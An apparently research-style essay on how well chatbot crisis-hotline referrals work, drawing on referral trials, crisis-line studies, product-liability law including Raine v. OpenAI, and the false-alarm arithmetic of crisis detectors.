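Social media platforms often show a hotline number automatically when someone searches for a word such as "suicide". Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, point out that little research has examined whether young people use these hotlines, or whether another kind of help would give them more hope. They ran a randomised test of a programme embedded in social media that a person completes in one sitting (a single-session intervention).

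Counting how many people use each kind of help would not compare them fairly. Someone can complete a short programme without leaving the platform, while using a hotline means contacting a stranger. More people would probably take up the programme simply because it is easier, as the research on effort and compliance suggests. Higher uptake alone wouldn't show that the programme put more people in contact with someone who could help, or that it kept anyone safe.

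### Why the trials disagree

The Dutch and Koko trials are close enough in design to compare directly. Both tried to correct people's reasons for avoiding crisis services.

| | Dutch trial | Koko trial |
|---|---|---|
| People eligible | 1,222 | 1,580 |
| People in the main result | 772 (63%) | 652 (41%) |
| What counted as use | Pressing "helpline" at the end of the test | Saying hours later that they had tried a service |
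| Used it, barrier message | 33.1% | 48.9% |
| Used it, standard referral | 35.7% | 39.8% |
| Barrier message, if missing people used nothing | 20.0% | 20.5% |
| Standard referral, if missing people used nothing | 23.5% | 16.1% |

The most obvious difference is how the studies measured the response. Van der Burgt and colleagues recorded a click, which people can't exaggerate, while Jaroszewski and colleagues relied on people's memory and honesty. The Dutch trial also included a self-reported measure, on which the tailored message did better. The results would therefore agree if messages like these improve what people say about seeking help more than what they do. However, counting clicks also misses anyone who decides later. Koko gave people several hours, and some may have used that time to contact a service.

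The control groups also differed. In the Dutch trial, the website asked everyone how likely they were to contact the helpline and what was stopping them, and only the message that followed varied. In the Koko trial, the control group was asked no such questions. Jaroszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the question about likelihood may have made people more likely to use a service. They also found that people who read about more barriers, or about particular ones, were no more likely to use a service. If the question caused most of the effect in the Koko trial, there would be no difference between the groups in the Dutch trial, because both had answered it.

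A third possibility is that the two trials dealt with different reasons for not contacting a hotline. The most common reason in the Dutch trial was the belief that one isn't really in danger. Koko deliberately left this reason out because a few sentences of fact can't correct the belief and might offend someone who is right about not being in danger. Fear of the police is easier to address because there is a reassuring statistic.

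The Dutch result deserves more weight because the trial measured behaviour and lost fewer participants to follow-up. It suggests that a better-worded message alone is unlikely to produce a gain as large as Koko's 9 percentage points, though a gain of 2 or 3 points would be compatible with both trials.

### A choice between two buttons

In the Dutch trial, about a third of each group pressed "helpline", though the researchers weren't testing this. The figure is 22% if everyone who dropped out is counted as not pressing it. By comparison, fewer than a tenth of ordinary visitors with severe suicidal thoughts reach the contact page.

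The trial had excluded the people most likely to call, which should have lowered its figure. One explanation is where the referral appeared. An ordinary visitor has to decide to look for the contact page, but people in the trial had to choose between "exit" and "helpline" before they could leave. The referral came when they had finished what they were doing, and accepting it was as easy as declining it.

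The experiment did not test this comparison, though, because both groups saw the same two buttons. Participants had volunteered for a study to improve the self-test, and volunteers may be more cooperative than other visitors. They had also just answered a question about what was stopping them from calling, which ordinary visitors don't get. The two figures also measure slightly different things, because a participant could press "helpline" out of curiosity or to avoid pressing "exit", and an ordinary visitor could call without opening the contact page.

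A company could run a simple, direct test by randomly showing users either a hotline number within a reply or a screen with two equally prominent buttons, then counting how many people in each group connect to the hotline. Zuromski and colleagues report that some platforms already let users contact a hotline from within the chat, but that no company has published how often people use these features and outside researchers can't get the data.

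### From a click to a conversation

Fewer people contact a crisis line than click on a link to one, but the size of the gap is unknown. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) says that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line. It concludes that chatbots should be prepared for at least an initial refusal, and points out that current laws don't specify what a chatbot should do next. Oregon's requirement for "additional intervention" comes closest, but it applies when the user continues to express suicidal thoughts, whether or not they turned down the referral.

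There is less evidence from chatbot users, and it is less encouraging. Zuromski and colleagues cite a study of adults who had used chatbots during a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, even though chatbots had referred them to one. The study was qualitative, so it can't show that nobody follows these referrals. People who called a hotline and stopped using the chatbot might also be less likely to take part in a study about chatbots.

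People who don't call a hotline may still seek help elsewhere. In a US study described by de Beaumont, a public health foundation, most adults who had a mental health crisis in the past year had looked for help, but few had used 988 or a mobile crisis team. They went to doctors, therapists and counsellors they already knew, or to informal support such as peers. A referral only to a hotline leaves out the sources of help that people are most likely to choose.

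Some people in crisis choose a chatbot as their source of help. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) found that people commonly turned to AI in a crisis because of a distressing situation with another person (40%), a worsening mental health condition (28%) or feeling overwhelmed by life (25%). One participant pointed out that crises also happen outside therapists' office hours. But crisis lines are typically open all night too, so availability can't be the only reason people choose AI.

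*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for emotional support. The more serious their condition, the less they wanted the chatbot to escalate a crisis, as help-negation would predict. A company that designs its referrals around the average user's preferences could therefore misjudge the people at highest risk. However, the survey measured stated preferences, which may not match what people would do.

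### When a referral feels like a dismissal

Some users complain that an automatic hotline message feels like a way of getting rid of them. They have finally said that they want to die, and the reply is a phone number they already know. These complaints are anecdotal and come from people who chose to describe a bad experience, so they can't show how common the reaction is or whether it stops anyone from seeking help. An interview study cited by Zuromski and colleagues gives them some support, since some participants found the referral distressing.

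The complaint is plausible, because more than half of the reluctant Koko users said they just wanted to chat, and a list of services did not offer them that. The complaint would be more plausible about a chatbot that also withdraws from the conversation after giving the number.

There is weak evidence in the other direction. About three quarters of the Koko users who answered the follow-up rated the app's bot as good at helping them, although it had shown all of them a list of crisis services. The share was higher among those who said they had used a service (79%) than among those who hadn't (70%). But users rated the bot as a whole, and those who felt dismissed may have been less likely to answer.

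Participants in Varadarajan's survey ranked honesty above warmth, which suggests that adding sympathetic phrases to a referral may not be enough. A chatbot could instead explain why it is suggesting the service and what will happen if the user gets in touch, then continue the conversation. It is not known whether this makes people more likely to call, and the Dutch result is a reason not to expect too much from wording.

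### What happens after someone answers

Most studies of crisis lines find that callers feel better by the end of the call, but the studies provide much weaker evidence that the call was the reason. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018. It rated 80% of them at high risk of bias and only one at low risk.

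Studies of crisis hotlines usually measure callers' distress at the start and end of a call, without a comparison group of people who didn't call. Since people tend to call when they feel worst, some would have felt better an hour later anyway. Many studies also left out callers at imminent risk of suicide, the people for whom a crisis referral matters most.

Only two of the studies were randomised trials. In the stronger one, Gould and colleagues monitored 1,507 calls to the US National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988). Callers whose counsellor had taken a course in suicide intervention were more likely to seem less suicidal by the end of the call (odds ratio 1.74). The trial is good evidence for training counsellors, but it can't show how calling compares with not calling, because everyone in it had reached a counsellor.

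Hotline quality varied a great deal. In a study of 1,431 US calls from 2003 and 2004, the person answering didn't ask about suicidal thoughts in half of the calls, and 15.6% of calls fell below minimum standards. In a later study, researchers listened to 241 calls at ten Californian hotlines in 2014. Callers' distress fell in 43% of calls on average, and the share ranged from 28% to 64% across the hotlines. The hotlines put an average of 7% of callers on hold, but one put 26% on hold. Even a short wait could lead someone who had struggled to dial to hang up. These figures are old and don't show how 988 performs today.

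Newer research is more positive but not much stronger. Spahn, Spangenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, reviewed 16 studies of phone and text support for adults. The studies of support from counsellors consistently found less distress or suicidal thinking afterwards. Results were mixed for a moderated forum where suicidal people supported one another, with 35% of users feeling better and 12% feeling worse. Spahn and colleagues call the evidence for phone and text services robust, but they did not formally assess the quality of the studies, most of which measured only short-term effects. Hoffberg and colleagues' more cautious view that the evidence is weak is therefore still the better guide.

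Text-based crisis services are the most relevant to chatbots, because chatbot users are already typing. In the largest study of such a service, 13,130 people completed a survey after using the US Lifeline's crisis chat. Two thirds of the suicidal users found it helpful, and 45% said they were less suicidal by the end. That is a worthwhile result for a single free conversation, even if some of the improvement would have happened anyway, but more than half did not report feeling less suicidal.

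Crisis counsellors also make referrals, usually to mental health care, and like chatbots they have difficulty getting people to follow through. In a US study that Spahn and colleagues include, only 44% of the suicidal or distressed callers who received such a referral used that care. The obstacles included cost, lack of insurance and callers' attitudes. All of these people had already managed to call a hotline and talk to a counsellor, which someone who has just read a phone number from a chatbot may not do.

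## When a warning is enough: engineering, legal and ethical tests

A warning that many people ignore can still be good enough if little goes wrong when they ignore it or if nothing better is available. Standards bodies, lawmakers and courts have set rules for how far a manufacturer may rely on warnings. These rules deal with the same problem in tyres, garbage trucks and medical devices, though none were written with suicidal chatbot users in mind and most don't bind chatbot companies.

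### Information as the last resort

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. BSI's *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, a summary from the British standards body, ranks a manufacturer's options in the same order as the safety hierarchy, with "information for safety", which includes warnings and instructions, last. A manufacturer can address the same hazard at either end of this ranking. For example, it can design a single-use device so that nobody can use it twice, or it can warn people not to reuse it.

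A crisis referral seems to be information rather than a protective measure, though a company might argue otherwise, since BSI counts alarms as protective measures and a referral also appears when danger arises. An alarm on a hospital monitor brings a nurse, whereas a referral relies on the person in danger to act. The Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, classes a pop-up about interacting medicines as information, even though it too appears at the moment of risk.

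The Johner Institute stresses that information still counts as a way to control risk, as long as the manufacturer has tried the better options first. According to BSI, the manufacturer must also verify that each measure works, check that it creates no new risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If that risk is too high and no further reduction is practicable, the benefits of the device have to outweigh it. Otherwise the manufacturer must change the device, abandon it or restrict its use, for example by excluding vulnerable patients. A chatbot company would find it hard to exclude vulnerable users, because someone can use the product for recipes and cover letters for months before becoming suicidal.

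Article 9 of the EU's AI Act sets a similar order. The provider of a high-risk AI system must reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", then control those it can't eliminate, and provide information. The provider must also consider foreseeable misuse, test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and consider whether the system is likely to harm under-18s or other vulnerable groups.

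These demanding rules mostly don't apply to general-purpose chatbots. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, such as screening job applicants. A chatbot sold for writing, study and conversation would usually fall outside the category, even if many of its users are in distress. The Act separately requires chatbots to tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but this is only a disclaimer. Even for high-risk systems, the information that Article 9 requires is meant for deployers, the organisations that put a system to use, and not for a person using it alone in a crisis.

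### A tyre with a clear warning

US courts have had to decide whether a manufacturer is liable when someone is hurt despite a clear warning. In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*, decided by the Texas Supreme Court in 1998, Roberto Martinez was mounting a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim when the tyre exploded. It had a label warning never to do this, with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air.

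Martinez had just removed a 16-inch tyre from the same rim, so he thought the rim was 16 inches too. The label also told workers to use a mounting machine, but his employer had no working one. Even if he had read and understood the label, he could still have failed to see that the warning applied to him, and he could not have followed all of it. Some people in the Dutch helpline trial had severe suicidal thoughts but considered their problems not serious enough, and so made a similar mistake about whether a message was meant for them.

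Martinez argued that a stronger bead, the wire-reinforced edge that holds a tyre to its rim, would have prevented the explosion. He didn't claim the warning was inadequate. Competitors had used such a bead since the early 1980s, and Goodrich adopted it in 1991, a year after making this tyre. The court upheld the damages Martinez had won.

To decide this, the court had to choose between two versions of the Restatement of Torts, a summary of US law on civil wrongs by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement is not binding until a court adopts it. Under the older version, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe when they did was not defective. The drafters of the third version rejected this. They wrote that a manufacturer should adopt a safer design, where one is reasonable, rather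 than rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk. Warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", they explained, because a warning may not reach users, and users may be inattentive or not motivated enough to follow it.

The drafters describe a worker, Jeremy, who loses his balance while jumping onto the back step of a garbage truck and gets his foot caught in the machinery. The truck has a warning in large red letters to keep hands and feet away. Jeremy may have agreed with the warning every working day, but he can't follow it while he is falling. Someone who goes from a first suicidal thought to an attempt within minutes, like many of the patients in Innsbruck, may be similarly unable to act on a warning. The comparison isn't exact, because some people in a crisis can still choose to call for help.

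Under the Texas court's ruling, a jury can still count the warning in the manufacturer's favour even if a safer design was available. The injured person has to show that the safety benefits of the other design outweigh its drawbacks, including any new dangers.

Other US courts have given warnings more weight. In *Remove Child Before Washing*, Moore and Lewis (2021) describe a federal appeals court that ruled for a jet ski manufacturer because it read South Carolina law to mean that an adequate warning defeats a design claim. They point out that the court didn't mention the state supreme court's adoption of the newer Restatement's test. The law professor David Owen, quoted in In Compliance Magazine, takes a middle position. He thinks ignoring a warning should ordinarily bar a claim if the danger was evident, ignoring the warning was a substantial cause of the harm, and the manufacturer had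 no simple way to design the danger out.

The rules differ most when no safer design is reasonable. Under the newer Restatement, an adequate warning is then normally enough, but a medical device manufacturer would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable or that the benefits outweighed it.

### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Sixteen-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, some of them about self-harm. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. In their complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim design defect and failure to warn separately. They bring each claim under both strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless, and negligence, which does.

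The parents' design claim depends on what else OpenAI could have done. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they allege that the company could stop dangerous conversations and flag them for human review, and that it already blocked requests involving copyrighted material. Fortune (2025) reports that they also allege OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that ChatGPT carried on even as self-harm flags on the account increased tenfold. The Center advised the family's lawyers, so this is also the plaintiffs' account.

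The copyright comparison only partly supports the claim that an alternative was feasible, because recognising a request for song lyrics is easier than working out whether a conversation about death is philosophical, fictional or a sign of danger. The allegation about the flags, if true, is more damaging, since OpenAI would already have done some of that harder work.

OpenAI replies that ChatGPT repeatedly directed Raine to seek help. The company also cites misuse and limited liability in its court filing, as Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*.

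Under the newer Restatement's reasoning, the referrals would help OpenAI more against the failure-to-warn claim than against the design claim. The parents could accept that every referral appeared and still argue that the product should have behaved differently, as Martinez did about the tyre. The repeated referrals suggest that OpenAI's safeguard was operating, but also that the danger continued after each one and that another might not be enough.

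OpenAI could argue that the alternatives, ending the conversation or having a human review it, were no safer. The Texas court agreed that a manufacturer shouldn't be liable for rejecting a design that would be just as dangerous in other circumstances, and ending a conversation could leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to. This argument is stronger against ending the conversation than against human review. To judge either alternative, a court would need evidence about what happens to other users, which one death can't provide.

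The Texas ruling doesn't bind a California court. In California, a jury can ask whether a product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

The court must also address whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If the court agrees, the company would be protected from strict product liability, though probably not from every negligence claim. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) contrasts this with the earlier case *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the court treated another company's chatbot as a product. Courts have ruled both ways on whether online platforms are products, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

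In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the Raine case with 11 others against OpenAI, although Matthew Raine opposed this, and paused them all until a trial judge took over. By December 1, 2026, the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) described the families that day as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in a single week in October.

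Even if these cases succeed, they can't show how often crisis referrals work. Someone who called the number and got help has no reason to sue, so the courts mostly hear about people for whom referrals failed.

### The case for leaving it to the user

Ausness (2014), in *Danger Is My Business*, argues that personal autonomy and consumer choice can sometimes outweigh safety in product law, because people are entitled to take up risky activities and to buy cheaper, less safe products. A suicidal person talking to a chatbot is in a very different position from such a consumer, but still has choices of their own, such as whom to tell and whether to call a hotline. A message that gives a hotline number and a reason to call leaves those choices with them.

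Many people in distress can still make decisions, as most psychiatric patients can about their treatment. A company that treated every distressed user as incapable would often be wrong, and being treated that way is itself a harm. It could also put users in danger, because a user who finds that mentioning suicide leads to being overruled can stop mentioning it, and then safeguards that depend on what they write won't work.

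Giving users information also protects their privacy better than some alternatives, such as human review, because software can show a phone number without anyone reading the conversation. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action from September 2026, in which two users allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy and that people at outside companies review conversations without users' consent. The allegations aren't specifically about crisis reviews, but users who fear that strangers will read their conversations may be less willing to confide in a chatbot about suicide.

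A referral also costs the company almost nothing, and a user who doesn't need it loses only a few seconds. Very few users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, so a more disruptive safeguard, if widely applied, could inconvenience a great many people who don't need it. The clicks in the Dutch trial suggest that some users who need a referral will use it.

Warnings may be most useful long before a crisis. Charbel Habib, who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son in April 2026, told reporters that the family had never worried about ChatGPT and that his son wouldn't have used it if he had known there was a risk. Nobody can know whether that is true, but a family that reads a warning before a crisis has time to discuss it and perhaps agree on rules, which is much easier than acting on a message during one.

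### The case against

The argument from choice depends on the person being able to use the choice. Someone who is certain nobody can help them, or who can't bring themselves to speak to a stranger, benefits little when a company leaves the decision to them. The people at highest risk may also be the least able or willing to follow a warning's advice.

The company can often prevent the harm more easily than the user can. Economists who study law call the party that can do this the least-cost avoider, and many think it should bear the responsibility. OpenAI can make one change to how ChatGPT responds to suicidal users, during ordinary working hours and with expert advice, and that change then applies in every conversation. If it relies on a warning instead, each user has to make the effort separately, while in crisis. Warnings look inexpensive partly because the company's expenses don't include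 that effort.

The autonomy argument mainly counts against overriding people's choices. If a chatbot declines to help write a suicide note, the user loses its help but remains free to do everything else. Sending police to the user's home interferes much more and needs a much better justification. Privacy is likewise a weak objection to changing what the model says, since a company can do that without having anyone read the conversation. Respect for adults is therefore a good reason to be careful about involving other people, but it does little to justify leaving the chatbot's own behaviour as it is.

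### A test in three questions

The following test combines the rules above with the research on why warnings fail. No court or standards body has adopted it.

1. Can the intended user notice, understand, apply and carry out the advice in the time available?
2. How grave is the harm if they can't, and is it reversible?
3. Is a feasible design change available, and what would it cost other users?

The first question separates understanding advice, recognising that it applies to you, and carrying it out. People like Martinez could know what a warning means and still not realise that it covers them. They may also be unable to follow it. Martinez had no mounting machine, and a suicidal teenager may have nowhere private to make a call. The company should ask the question about the people who will need the message, in the state they will be in at the time. It can't avoid this by saying that it designed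 the product for calm adults, because its own usage figures show that suicidal people use it.

The second and third questions come from the balancing in the Restatement and ISO 14971. The risk that remains once there is a warning is roughly:

remaining risk = chance that a user is in danger × chance that the warning fails them × severity of the harm

A design change is worth making if the reduction in this risk outweighs the expense, the burden on other users and any new dangers. Nobody can agree on a number for the severity of a death, so the formula can't settle an argument on its own, but it can show why using a warning's success rate among all users is a mistake. In an invented example, a warning works for 60% of all users but only 20% of those in danger. A company that used the overall figure would put the chance of failure at 40% when it is 80% for users in danger, and so would underestimate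 their remaining risk by half.

### A student, a parent and a person in crisis

The table applies the test to three messages that the same chatbot might show.

| | Accuracy notice for a student | Medication caution for a worried parent | Hotline number for someone in acute crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they act on it in time? | Usually | Usually, if it is specific | Some can, but others have only minutes or don't think it applies to them |
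| Harm if they don't | A wrong answer, usually correctable | Possibly serious and lasting | Possibly death |
| A feasible design change | Link to sources | Ask about the child and the medicine before answering | Stop helping with dangerous tasks, or connect the user to a person |
| Cost to other users | Very small | A few extra questions | Unwanted refusals and false alarms |
| Is the message enough? | Yes, in most cases | Only alongside a safer answer | No |

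A student using ChatGPT for an essay will probably stop noticing the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" within days. That is tolerable, because the student would lose a few marks for a wrong date and can look the date up. The company should probably also add links to sources, since they cost little and make checking easier, but it doesn't need to do much more.

Suppose a child has a fever at two in the morning and a parent asks a chatbot how much medicine to give. "Consult a professional" is hard to follow at that hour, but the parent can immediately act on "Check the dose for your child's weight on the label." The chatbot could also ask for the child's age and weight and the exact product, and decline to give a figure without them. This protects a parent who is too tired to read the caution, though it slightly delays everyone else.

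If a child has a bad reaction to a medicine, giving the parent an emergency number will probably work well, even though the harm could be grave and there might be very little time. The parent can see the danger, badly wants help and has no reason to hide anything from the person who answers. A suicidal user may get almost the same message, with as much at stake and as little time, but have none of these advantages. Whether a phone number is enough therefore depends less on how grave the harm is than on whether the person who sees the number wants help and is able to ask for it.

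In an acute crisis, then, the crisis line number fails the test as the only protection. It should stay, because it does little harm and some people use it. But its failure doesn't justify every alternative, since the alternatives burden different people. Refusing to write a farewell note may frustrate a novelist, ending a conversation may isolate the person in crisis, and alerting someone else takes away some of the user's privacy. A company has to apply the third question to each of these measures separately.

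The system also has to distinguish between the three kinds of user. All of them use the same chat interface, and a student who asked about an essay in the afternoon may be in crisis that night.

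## Recognising a user in crisis

A company can show everyone an accuracy notice because reading it takes almost no effort. But it can't refuse every request for help with a farewell letter, or message a relative of every user who sounds tired. It has to target safeguards like these, so it must first work out which users are in crisis. If it misses someone, the safeguard never starts, and a false alarm needlessly burdens someone who is not in crisis.

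### From a message to an action

Detection usually begins with signals in what the user writes. Some are explicit, such as a statement that they want to die, while others, such as poor sleep or hopelessness, are weak evidence on their own. A classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, turns the signals into a risk score, and the product acts if the score passes a threshold.

The company chooses the threshold at which the detector flags a user. A lower threshold catches more users in crisis but also flags more users who are not. Sensitivity is the share of users in crisis whom the detector flags, and specificity is the share of other users whom it does not flag.

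*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared three filters on 1,800 simulated messages, half of them crises. OpenAI's general moderation tool had a specificity of 99.9% but a sensitivity of only 41.9%, partly because it isn't designed to cover every kind of crisis in the test. A filter from Verily, the health company where most of the researchers work, had a specificity of 99.2% and a sensitivity of 99.0%. But 91% of the crisis messages in Verily's dataset stated the risk outright. On messages from another dataset, the filter's specificity fell to 85.9%, so a detector's error rates may not hold for a company's own users.

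Some systems add a second check. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026) describe one built by their employer, Sword Health. A fast classifier reads each message along with the conversation so far. A reasoning model then reviews anything the classifier flags, to separate real risk from exaggeration or talk about the past. If it confirms the risk, the system gives the chatbot instructions for a crisis response.

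An AI system can respond to signs of crisis in a way the user barely notices. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models, which the company said apply safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

### What OpenAI counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) provides the best-known figures on how many chatbot users may be in crisis. It reports that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. NPR used the first figure to estimate that 1.35 million of 900 million weekly users were affected, and the second figure would correspond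 to about 630,000.

OpenAI also found that about 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, asked outside mental health experts to review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real ChatGPT traffic. It calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially. Because the conversations are rare, small differences in method can change the figures a lot. OpenAI also says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of these conversations.

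If OpenAI's measuring system wrongly flagged just 0.1% of users, those errors would make up two thirds of a 0.15% figure, unless OpenAI corrected for them. Missed conversations would make the figure too low.

The 0.15% figure also does not measure how many people are in acute crisis. It can include people who describe a suicide plan but are not in immediate danger, and leave out people in immediate danger who ask ChatGPT only about other things or do not use it at all.

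### One message at a time

*Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise a crisis in a single message and how they respond. It sorted messages into six kinds of crisis, with a seventh label for messages that showed none. The six were suicidal thoughts, self-harm, anxiety crises, violent thoughts, substance abuse or withdrawal, and risk-taking. The messages came from 12 public datasets of counselling transcripts, forum posts and simulated conversations.

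In the detection test, four experts and three models labelled the same 206 messages. GPT-4o mini did best, matching an expert's label 74% of the time on average, while two experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time. The experts' disagreement shows that there is often no agreed right answer for a detector to match, and the model's higher figure doesn't make it a better judge than they are. The experts disagreed most about anxiety. When one labelled a message an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. They rarely confused suicidal thoughts with anything else, which is more encouraging for suicide prevention.

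Five models answered about 2,000 further messages three times each, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The share graded harmful ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.79% for Grok 4 Fast. These averages are low partly because 60% of the messages showed no crisis. For messages about self-harm, the share was 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and 17.5% for Grok 4 Fast. The ranking is a poor guide to current products because all five models date from 2024 or 2025 and the grader was also one of the models tested.

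Some people in distress signal it indirectly, by asking for information about harming themselves without saying why. The more lasting finding, from Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, is that models often gave such questions a neutral, factual answer, even though they could label the same message as a sign of crisis when asked to. That is a good argument for running a separate detector that triggers an action, instead of relying on the model that answers the question.

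However, the models received each message without any conversation history. A bare request for information is ambiguous to a person too, and the earlier conversation may clarify it.

### Signs that add up

Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested whether models put such signs together. They worked with three community mental health support workers to write a conversation in which a user asks for everyday help, such as what to cook with pasta and an egg, and makes five passing remarks, each too minor to suggest a crisis by itself. In the depression version, the user mentions sleeping badly, eating little, struggling to concentrate, lacking motivation and avoiding people. Other versions covered psychosis and domestic abuse.

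In one condition, the user made all five remarks in message 21. In the other, the user made one remark in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Two support workers decided how strongly the model should respond by message 21, from gently suggesting support to putting the user's safety before the task. They decided that the response should be almost the same in both conditions. The table shows how often each model's reply was at least as strong as the workers thought it should be.

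| Model | All remarks in one message | Remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

GPT-5.5 made at least a gentle suggestion of support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, so the 3% figure understates how often it responded to signs of a crisis. However, the support workers usually wanted more than a gentle suggestion. The scoring also favours caution, because a model that urged every user to get help would score very well. Peart and colleagues say that future tests should include harmless remarks, to check that models don't interrupt ordinary conversations with safety messages.

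OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), published two months before Peart and colleagues finished testing, says the company trained ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge over a conversation. It also introduces "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them in a later conversation, when a request that looks harmless by itself may mean something different. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns.

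In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases, safe responses about suicide and self-harm improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how many unsafe responses remain. A 50% improvement could be a rise in safe responses from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The two sets of results are compatible. Peart and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through the programming interface, without ChatGPT's own instructions or safety systems. OpenAI's work also focused on acute risks such as suicide, whereas the remarks in the Oxford study were deliberately less serious. A product could have become much better at connecting a suicidal statement with a suspicious question days later and still overlook someone who is slowly getting worse.

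A system also has to detect a crisis in time. The Sword Health system flagged 92% of the simulated conversations in which psychologists saw a risk of harm to the user or others. It flagged 55% of them at the same message as the psychologists, 14% one message later, and 21% at least two messages later. The psychologists often disagreed with one another about when the risk began, so some of these delays are debatable. But a two-message delay could be serious for someone who, like nearly half of the Innsbruck patients, has ten minutes or less between the first thought of suicide and the attempt.

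### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a company checks a million users in a week and 0.15% of them, or 1,500 people, are in crisis. The percentage is OpenAI's, used here for convenience, although it doesn't count acute crises. Suppose too that the detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. These rates are not measurements of any product.

The detector finds 1,350 of the 1,500 people in crisis and misses 150. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which makes 9,985 false alarms. Of the 11,335 alerts, only about 12% are right. In general:

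share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence here is the share of users who are in crisis. The result is so low because 666 users are not in crisis for each one who is, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alerts than correct ones. The table compares other assumed detectors for the same million users.

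| Sensitivity | Specificity | People in crisis found | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 100% | 99% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises the share of alerts that are correct to about 57%, while finding every person in crisis barely changes that share. A company can often reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for an alert, but it then misses more people. In the last row, 90% of alerts are correct, but 600 people in crisis get no response.

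Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, studied real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs most of them. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six. An AI model used to audit the conversations had flagged all six, though six cases are too few to show that it would rarely miss anyone. Despite a specificity of 99.2%, only 6 of its 11 flags were right. Such a risk appeared in 1% of these conversations, several times the share OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT users.

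A detector can wrongly flag a much larger share of users than of messages. If its errors were independent, a detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of messages would flag about 9.5% of people who send 100 harmless messages in a week (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The errors probably aren't independent, because a user who is writing a crime novel will set it off repeatedly and most others never will. Even so, a company should find out how many people a detector flags before deciding what to do to them.

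### How sure a company has to be

The first detector in the table raises about 7.4 false alarms for every correct alert. An action taken in response to its alerts is therefore worthwhile only if the benefit to one person in crisis outweighs the total burden on about 7.4 people who are not.

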